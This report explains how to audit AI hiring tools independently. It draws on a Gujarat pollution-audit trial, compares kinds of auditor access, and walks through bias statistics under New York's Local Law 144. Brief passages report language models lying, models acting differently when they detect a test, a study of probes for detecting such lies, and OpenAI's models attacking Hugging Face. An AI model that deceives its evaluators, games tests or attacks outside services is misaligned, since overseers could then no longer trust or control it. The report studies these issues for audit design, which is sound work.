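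Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
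- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

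The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, where the misreporting was especially blatant, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but the repeat measurements showed 59% over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements, apparently because auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

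Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones. Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, this was a 28% reduction.

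The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. A flat fee from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

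In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose the pairings. J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, presents this as a success in an account that gives no figures for audit accuracy since the expansion.

### How far the trial applies to AI

AI auditors have much the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors had under the old system. A company that wants a hiring tool approved can choose the audit firm, bargain over its fee and hire a different one next year. The trial is therefore good evidence that the problem is worth fixing, and that ordinary audit firms will report more honestly when their incentives change.

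The Gujarat results are hard to transfer to AI audits because pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and everyone in Gujarat measured it by the same method. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a tool is fair, both may have measured correctly but used different definitions. A bonus for matching the second auditor would then make the first lose money for disagreeing honestly. Such a bonus could work only for narrow questions, such as the career-break test, where the contract fixes the method and the pass mark.

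Software audits are easier to repeat than tests of chimney smoke, which varies from day to day. A company can keep a copy of the audited version and let a second auditor run exactly the same applications through it. This is harder with an online service that the vendor updates without notice, or a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question.

The supply of auditors also differs. In the first year, 42 audit firms were active among fewer than 500 plants, which was enough to assign auditors by lottery. For the most capable AI models, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work in specialised safety evaluation, most of them at a handful of organisations. Few of those organisations could examine, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Hiring tools are more similar to one another, and more firms can test them.

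Finally, the plants had reason to fear the regulator. About 10% of those in the study had lost their water or electricity as a penalty at least once in the previous year. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. Randomly assigning auditors could make AI audits more truthful even where no regulator acts on the results, but there would be much less reason to expect the AI systems to improve.

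### Remedies for the independence problem

Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest most directly, since a client who cannot choose the auditor cannot seek out one likely to give a favorable opinion. It requires someone with the authority to impose the choice and a list of auditors who are all competent to do the work. It therefore suits audits that the law requires, especially of common products such as hiring software. When an audit needs rarer expertise, a regulator could choose at random from the three or four qualified firms.

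When fees are pooled, an auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing the client, but someone has to run the pool. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, industry levies and business customers as possible sources of funding. They recommend none of them because there is so little evidence, though they call for progress by the end of 2026. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have a stake in how auditors are paid.

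Some see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about harms it may have to pay for. An applicant who never learns why an AI tool rejected her won't make a claim, so the insurer has little reason to look for cases like hers. An industry body might favour lenient auditors to benefit its members. For legally required audits, a fund run by the regulator seems the better choice, if it pays enough for the work.

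Disclosing payments costs little and needs no new institution. The audit report can state who chose the auditor, what the fee was, what other work the auditor does for the client and how much of the auditor's income comes from that client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor with only a few large AI developers as clients would struggle to stay below that threshold. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please a client that might hire it again.

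A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight between an auditor and its client. It discourages auditors from being lenient with a possible future employer and keeps former employees from judging their own work. But the field has few experts, so a long ban could exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a company's recent employees handle narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties and owns no shares in the company. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at each plant for a similar reason, but false reports were still common.

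Experts disagree about whether auditors should be accredited. Lam and colleagues consider accreditation essential, and Farley and Lansang want professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. But respondents to *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 proposed regulations. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a system, but it does little to stop competent auditors from being lenient when they have a reason to be, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. California's planned register of AI auditors will have the same problem unless someone checks the registered firms' work.

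An oversight body could do that checking. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Lam and colleagues mention a familiar objection, the "regress of mistrust", in which each layer of checking needs another layer to check it. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the pollution again rather than reviewing the auditors' paperwork. An AI oversight body might avoid the regress in a similar way, by repeating a random sample of tests.

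Of these remedies, random assignment, separate payment and repeat testing have the strongest evidence behind them, but that evidence is for all three used together. The haulage company can adopt parts of this combination without waiting for a law. Its board, instead of the personnel department, could choose one of three qualified firms at random and agree a fixed fee for three years, under a contract that the company cannot end because of a finding. It could also pay a second firm to rerun 50 of the 500 pairs of applications, chosen at random after the auditor has handed in the results.

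## Getting the access and evidence an audit needs

Even an independent auditor can judge a system only from the evidence available. For the haulage company's ranking tool, this could range from the vendor's website to interviews with the engineers. The table lists types of evidence in order, from what anyone can get to what companies are usually most reluctant to give.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
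|---|---|---|
| Public pages | What the vendor promises | Whether the promises are true |
| Test accounts | What one applicant sees, such as a form that rejects gaps between jobs | Whether other applicants get the same treatment |
| Paired inputs | Whether changing one detail changes the result | How real applicants fare |
| Programming interface, through which software can send inputs automatically | How the tool responds to thousands of inputs of the auditor's choice | What recruiters do with the ranking |
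| Logs and outcome data | Whom the tool put forward and whom the company hired | Why the tool ranked people that way, or how rejected applicants would have performed |
| Training data | Whose careers the tool learned from, and who is missing | How the finished tool behaves |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The calculation behind every score | Why the developers built it that way, or how the company uses it |
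| Internal documents | What the company knew, and who approved the release | Anything that staff did not write down |
| Staff interviews | Why people made their decisions | How often something happens |

Deep access does not replace simpler kinds of access. An auditor who has the weights of a hiring model still needs the logs to find out who got an interview. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

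Auditors often classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and white-box access includes the weights, but "grey-box" is ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues use it for a partial view of a model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs, prompts and similar records, which a company can hold without seeing inside the model. An audit contract should therefore list the specific files and permissions.

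### How access limits the conclusions

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access to the finished system. Its main reason is that developers can build very different models from the same training data or with the same training procedure. An auditor who sees only the data or the procedure can spot warning signs but cannot tell how the finished model behaves.

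Those warning signs can still be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's software for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have asked Facebook to justify it, but would have needed results from the running system to measure the harm.

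Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box testing is relatively cheap to repeat, works on tools with different designs and does not expose the code. But like a crash test, it cannot reveal what the developer knew or intended, which often matters in court. An auditor needs documents and interviews to establish that.

If an auditor presumes that a tool complies until the evidence proves otherwise, the vendor has a reason to hand over as little as possible, whereas presuming that the tool does not comply gives the vendor a reason to supply evidence. Cen and Alur also warn that a statistical test can reject its starting assumption but cannot confirm it. An auditor who looks for bias and finds no significant difference has not shown that the tool is fair, especially if the sample was small.

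### What 1,000 paired résumés can show

Suppose the auditor makes two copies of each of 1,000 résumés, identical except that one has a name common among white people and the other a name common among Black people. In 942 pairs, both copies get the same result. In 40 pairs only the white-named copy gets past the cut-off, and in 18 only the Black-named copy does. The gap in pass rates is (40 − 18) ÷ 1,000, or 2.2 percentage points.

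To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different results:

(|40 − 18| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 18) = 441 ÷ 58 ≈ 7.6

If names made no difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Because nothing else differed within a pair, the auditor can conclude that names affected who got through, at least for these résumés, this version of the tool and this cut-off.

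The invented figures are scaled down from a real result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put 24,024 pairs through each of 14 language models, which answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. With a bias of that size, a test of 1,000 pairs would give a significant result more than three-quarters of the time.

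Smaller biases are easy to miss. Google's Gemma-4-31B favoured Black names by 0.67 percentage points. In 1,000 pairs, that would typically mean about 15 pairs favouring the Black name and eight favouring the white one, and the test would miss the bias about four times in five. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white ones, so an auditor should test for bias in both directions. However, the apparent reversal over time is based on a single older model, and none of the tests involved a real employer's hiring system.

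An average can also hide arbitrary decisions. If 30 pairs favour one name and 30 the other, the gap is zero, but the name changed the result in 60 pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found this kind of harm, with no consistent direction, in hiring systems based on language models. In Gao and colleagues' study, one small Llama model gave different answers in about 15% of pairs, though its overall gap was only 3 points. The auditor should report both the overall gap and the share of pairs with different answers.

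Names are also uncertain signals of race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites evidence that names common among the children of highly educated mothers signal race less strongly than other names in the same racial group. A name may also suggest social class, so its effect can't be attributed to race alone.

### Why a name test does not reveal how real applicants fare

If the vendor deleted every name before scoring, both copies in each pair would get the same result and the tool would pass the name test. But it might still put forward half of the applicants with unbroken work histories and only a tenth of those with career breaks. If 40% of the women and 5% of the men had taken a break, the tool would put forward 34% of the women and 48% of the men.

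In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of evidence using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They varied the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender in each application, and asked eight language models to rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated the versions with female or minority names moderately higher.

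The real applicants' results depended on the cut-off. When the researchers counted only a rating of 5 from GPT-3.5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white ones. When they also counted a 4, white applicants passed more often, although the sample was too small for precise estimates. These differences could reflect the applicants' qualifications as well as bias in the model.

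Removing names and pronouns had little effect on how the groups fared. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the rest of the application, for example from jobs that one gender does more often. The paired test is good evidence about the effect of a name, but an auditor needs records of real applicants to find out what happened to them.

### Errors from scarce and synthetic data

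Such records often arrive incomplete. To test how much this matters, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in *Access Denied*, using public data on about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia and 222,000 people on low incomes in New York. They built models to predict reoffending and public health insurance coverage, measured the racial gap in each model's results, and measured it again after reducing the quality of the audit data.

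Small samples sometimes showed the wrong group as disadvantaged by the model. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs at least several hundred good records for each group, and more if the data is incomplete.

Leaving out an important model input could make a large gap look small, and this is hard for an auditor to notice without a full list of the inputs. Missing values also affected the estimates when one group had more of them than the other. When only 1% of the most important values were missing for the disadvantaged group, 28% of the estimates fell outside the range that the complete data gave.

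Synthetic data was the worst substitute. To protect privacy, a company can use software that learns the patterns in its real records and generates records of made-up people with similar patterns. All four generators the researchers tried understated the disparities between groups, and one made the groups appear to fare equally whatever the truth. This method differs from the 1,000 pairs, in which the auditor deliberately changes a name to see whether the result changes. Synthetic applicants are a poor guide to real ones because the software may remove the differences the auditor is looking for.

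Group totals worked much better, even after the researchers added random noise so that nobody could work out an individual's record. The results became unreliable only when the sample was small or the noise was very heavy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only group totals to investigate a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances, and its analysis served as evidence of discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But the haulage company's auditor could not learn anything about career breaks from totals for women and men.

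The auditor should therefore ask for every application from the audit period, including incomplete ones, with all the details the tool used. If there are too many to check, the auditor, not the company, should choose the sample. Records that omit applicants' sex or race are another problem.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor needs enough data and computing power as well as access to the model, which is what auditors and companies usually argue about. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these three can make up for a lack of another.

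Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. In each task, they varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power.

| Task | Systems audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
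| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added how strongly the model favoured that answer. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times and tested the probes on examples they had not used for training.

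Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring the fairness gap. The researchers found that more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Deeper access cut it by 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between outputs, which the auditor can already see.

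For manipulation, the probes did better than guessing only when they had access to more than the model's answers. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters they had. Seeing the strength of each answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing, and using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69.

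In lie detection, scored on the same scale, using the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More training data partly made up for the lack of hidden layers. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 for probes trained on 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes trained with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

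These scores came from lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model deliberately gave a different answer to a user who stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more data often made the probes slightly worse on new lies, perhaps because they had learned features specific to the lies they were trained on.

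The study supports choosing access to suit the audit's question, but its numbers are a poor basis for a general rule. The first two tasks used artificial data with only five details per case, far simpler than a résumé. A better-designed probe might also achieve more with the same access. The paper's charts show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor who gets one attempt will probably do worse.

If the haulage company is worried about how women and men fare, the study suggests asking for more applications before asking for the weights. The weights matter more if the company suspects the vendor is faking the tool's answers. A simpler precaution is to send the test applications through the company's ordinary account, mixed in with real ones, so that the vendor cannot easily single them out. Some advanced models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

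### Which audit tools exist

Auditors also need software and guides. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by audit stage, and some tools fit more than one stage. The counts vary slightly within the paper, and those below come from its main text.

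| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 |
| Giving auditors controlled access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

An auditor can choose from many checklists and fairness calculators, but has little help finding the systems that most need auditing or getting anyone to act on the results. Even in the stages of an audit that have many tools, practitioners found many standards too vague, and some doubted whether popular methods for explaining a model's decisions were valid.

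The researchers found no tools designed for cleaning and managing audit data, although practitioners spent much of their time on it. One government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and how to combine them. Journalists and other outsiders often wrote their own programs to collect data from websites, then had to keep repairing those programs.

Large companies built most of the tools for controlled access, so the organisations under scrutiny often decided what auditors could see. One journalist preferred to study a system's outputs from outside, because outputs show the effects on people, and warned that "inside access can actually be a trap". The catalogue covers mainly English-language tools and none found after September 2023.

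### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies usually cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit auditors' access, and these are real concerns. According to Goyal and colleagues, people with access only to a programming interface can copy a model's abilities, extract some of its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Hiring records contain personal details that applicants never agreed to share with an auditor. Some companies also fear that people who know how a system works will game it.

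The law recognises some of these concerns. California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep information confidential. But Zaccour and colleagues point out that European data protection law also requires data to be adequate for its purpose. Although applicants' records need protection during an audit, privacy is seldom a good reason to give auditors data too poor to use.

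Access restrictions can undermine even a simple test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query limits may prevent statistically significant results. If the ranking tool's vendor accepted only 50 test applications a day, submitting 1,000 pairs of applications would take 40 days, and the vendor might update the tool before the auditor finished.

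On-site inspection is one way to let auditors examine code and records that never leave the building, but it works only if the auditors control the questions. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

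A secure room or computing environment suits repeated work better. The DRCF has proposed a "third-party sandbox" in which owners share algorithms and outsiders analyse them without exposing private data. The auditor could take away tables of results while the applicants' records stayed inside. A trusted third party should run the environment, because a company that ran it could watch the auditor's queries and guess what the audit was about to find. The haulage company could write this access into its contract with the vendor, with a confidentiality clause that covers the code and personal data but not the findings.

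None of this helps researchers the company wants to keep out. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms, but the journalist in Ojewale and colleagues' study doubted that this would allow "real accountability", because platforms had undermined earlier access schemes. The journalist would have preferred an exemption from the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

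Researchers have reason to worry about retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of a group studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let users donate data. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the Commission called the statement inaccurate.

Since 2020, US courts have read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly, and a federal court ruled that breaching a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against. Legal protection for good-faith research would therefore need to cover civil claims as well as criminal charges. It could reasonably require researchers to collect only the personal data they need, keep it secure and avoid disrupting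 the service.

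## Calculating a bias audit of a hiring tool

Once an auditor has the applicants' records, most of the arithmetic in a bias audit is simple division. Interpreting the results is harder, because they depend heavily on how many people applied, whose details are missing and where the employer sets the cut-off.

The best-known method comes from New York City's audit law, Local Law 144. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets it out. Suppose the haulage company opens a depot in the city and has to follow this method.

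### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate both measures with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for the same job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

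| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

New York requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form large US companies use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to end this reporting, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York's rule still uses the form to define its groups, so the city may have to write the categories into the rule itself.

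The auditor also has to check that being selected benefits the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues found two tools for which it did not, including one that detects plagiarism. If such a tool flagged 10% of women and 5% of men, women would have the higher "selection rate" and an impact ratio of 1, while men would have a ratio of 0.5 and look like the disadvantaged group.

### The four-fifths rule

The women's ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold that US agencies set in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. The tool in the example just meets the threshold, but if it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78.

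The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

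Federal agencies are abandoning the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 guidelines on adverse impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them in December. Employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a discriminatory effect, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

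New York's calculation does not change, because Local Law 144 never set a minimum ratio. Although 0.8 was always a poor threshold for passing a tool, auditors can still look more closely when a ratio falls below it.

### How the number of applicants changes the evidence

A ratio of 0.8 can be weak or strong evidence of a real difference, depending on how many people applied. The auditor can check this with a two-proportion test, which measures the gap between two rates against the gap that chance alone would typically produce. (McNemar's test, which suited the paired résumés, does not apply here because the men and women are different people.) In the example, the tool advanced 90 of 200 applicants, or 0.45 overall, so the test statistic is:

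z = (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

The usual threshold for significance is a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance would produce about 5% of the time if the tool treated men and women alike. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as this one about 16% of the time, so the evidence is weak. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the tool advanced 500 men and 400 women, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but z would be about 4.5. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 audits.

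A confidence interval is often more useful than z because it is on the same scale as the ratio. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the women's ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with either a severe disadvantage or none. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.73 to 0.88. The larger audit gives strong evidence that women do worse, but it does not establish whether their long-run ratio is above or below 0.8.

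Very large samples create the opposite problem. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and the tool advanced 50% of the men and 48% of the women, z would be about 2.8. The difference would be statistically significant, but the ratio would be 0.96 and few people would call the gap large. The auditor should report the size of the gap as well as the test result.

Comparing many groups at once also produces low ratios by chance. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combinations. If each combination has 50 applicants, and every applicant has the same 50% chance of advancing, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest will typically be about 0.6. An auditor who finds one ratio below 0.8 among 14 small groups has a reason to collect more data, but not yet much evidence of bias.

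New York City allows auditors to leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*, they must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and rate. The paper also urges caution about rates from very small groups, such as the group of four people in one of the city's sample tables.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) argues that the city should abolish the 2% exclusion because it can remove Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, who are among those the law is meant to protect. Both objections are reasonable, and an auditor could satisfy them by publishing every group's figures with a confidence interval and, if the tool has not changed, combining several years of data for the smallest groups.

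### Applicants whose sex is unknown

Some applicants do not state their sex or race. Under New York's rule, the auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues propose a way to work out how much including them could change the ratios.

Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, 50 people apply to the haulage company without stating their sex. The method assumes that all 50 are women and calculates the lowest and highest rates at which the tool could have advanced women. The lowest is 40 of 150, if the tool rejected all 50, and the highest is 90 of 150, if it advanced them all.

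40 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.27, and 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60

Dividing these by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.20. The audit's figure of 0.8 could therefore conceal a severe disadvantage for women or an advantage. (At the top of the range women would have the higher rate, so a report that followed the law's definition would give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.83.)

The assumption is extreme because it requires all 50 people to be of the same sex and get the same result. If half were women, as among the other applicants, the women's rate would lie between 40/125 and 65/125, and the ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues also tried this milder assumption, but earlier research suggested that people with missing details are unlikely to resemble the other applicants.

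The method is not extreme enough in one respect, because it keeps the men's rate at 0.5. The company may know what happened to the 50 people without knowing their sex. Suppose its records show that 20 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 60/150, and the ratio would still be 0.8. But if the 20 who advanced were men and the 30 who did not were women, the men's rate would be 70/120 and the women's 40/130, and the ratio would fall to 0.53.

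Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, as well as the range. The haulage company could also reduce the number of unknowns by asking for sex and race on a separate form and telling applicants that recruiters will not see it.

### Why comparing shares above the median can mislead

For tools that give each applicant a score, like the haulage company's, New York uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

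The median is convenient because a vendor can calculate the ratio without knowing each customer's cut-off. But an employer with thousands of applications for a few jobs will not interview the top half. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that looking at a single point misses differences elsewhere in the scores. An invented case with 100 men and 100 women shows the problem:

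| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 to 79 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 to 49 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 to 19 | 30 | 10 |

The median lies just below 50, and 50 people from each group score above it. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the company interviews only people who score 80 or more, 30 men and 10 women qualify, and the women's ratio is 0.33. If a short-staffed depot accepts anyone who scores 20 or more, 90 women and 70 men qualify, and the men's ratio is 0.78. The audit would still report a ratio of 1 in both cases.

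Filippi and colleagues found milder examples in real data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. They used the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates to compare the ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

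Across the ten models, the researchers made 20 comparisons, one by sex and one by ethnicity for each model. In four of them, using the median instead of the actual cut-off changed whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of these, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median, though in one case the two ratios were nearly the same, at 0.79 and 0.80. In the fourth, a group's ratio was below 0.8 only at the median. DCWP's first draft would have compared groups' average scores instead, and by that method every group was above 0.8 in all four cases.

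The researchers propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, so that measure would not have revealed the problem at the company's real cut-off either. The share was 65%, below the researchers' suggested minimum of 80%.

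They accept that an auditor who knows the cut-off should use it. They all work for the audit firm Holistic AI, which stands to gain from more elaborate measures, but anyone can check their argument with a table like the one above. The haulage company should ask for the ratio at each depot's actual cut-off, and at slightly higher and lower ones in case a manager changes it.

### What Gerchick and colleagues found in 116 audits

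Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and copying the figures into one dataset. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. Two of the six work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team has published its data and code.

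In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is compatible with an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, because an audit with 20 ratios counts towards the 53% if just one of them is low. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups, while others may reflect real bias, and readers often cannot tell which from the published figures.

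Missing demographic data was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios, or 28% under the milder assumption. These two percentages show how uncertain the audits are, not how many tools discriminate.

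The source of the data was sometimes a bigger problem than the gaps in it. New York allows "test data" when an employer lacks enough real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every ratio will be close to 1, however badly the tool treats real people. In another audit, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

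Of the reports, 75% used real records, but the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the haulage company's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The vendor's other customers, with different cut-offs, advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 0.5 for men and 0.475 for women, a ratio of 0.95. The haulage company could publish that ratio even though its own tool advances women at half the rate of men.

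Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, suspected from the mix of applicants in some audits that none of the data came from New York. Eticas sells software for these audits, but the suspicion is consistent with the law, which does not require local data.

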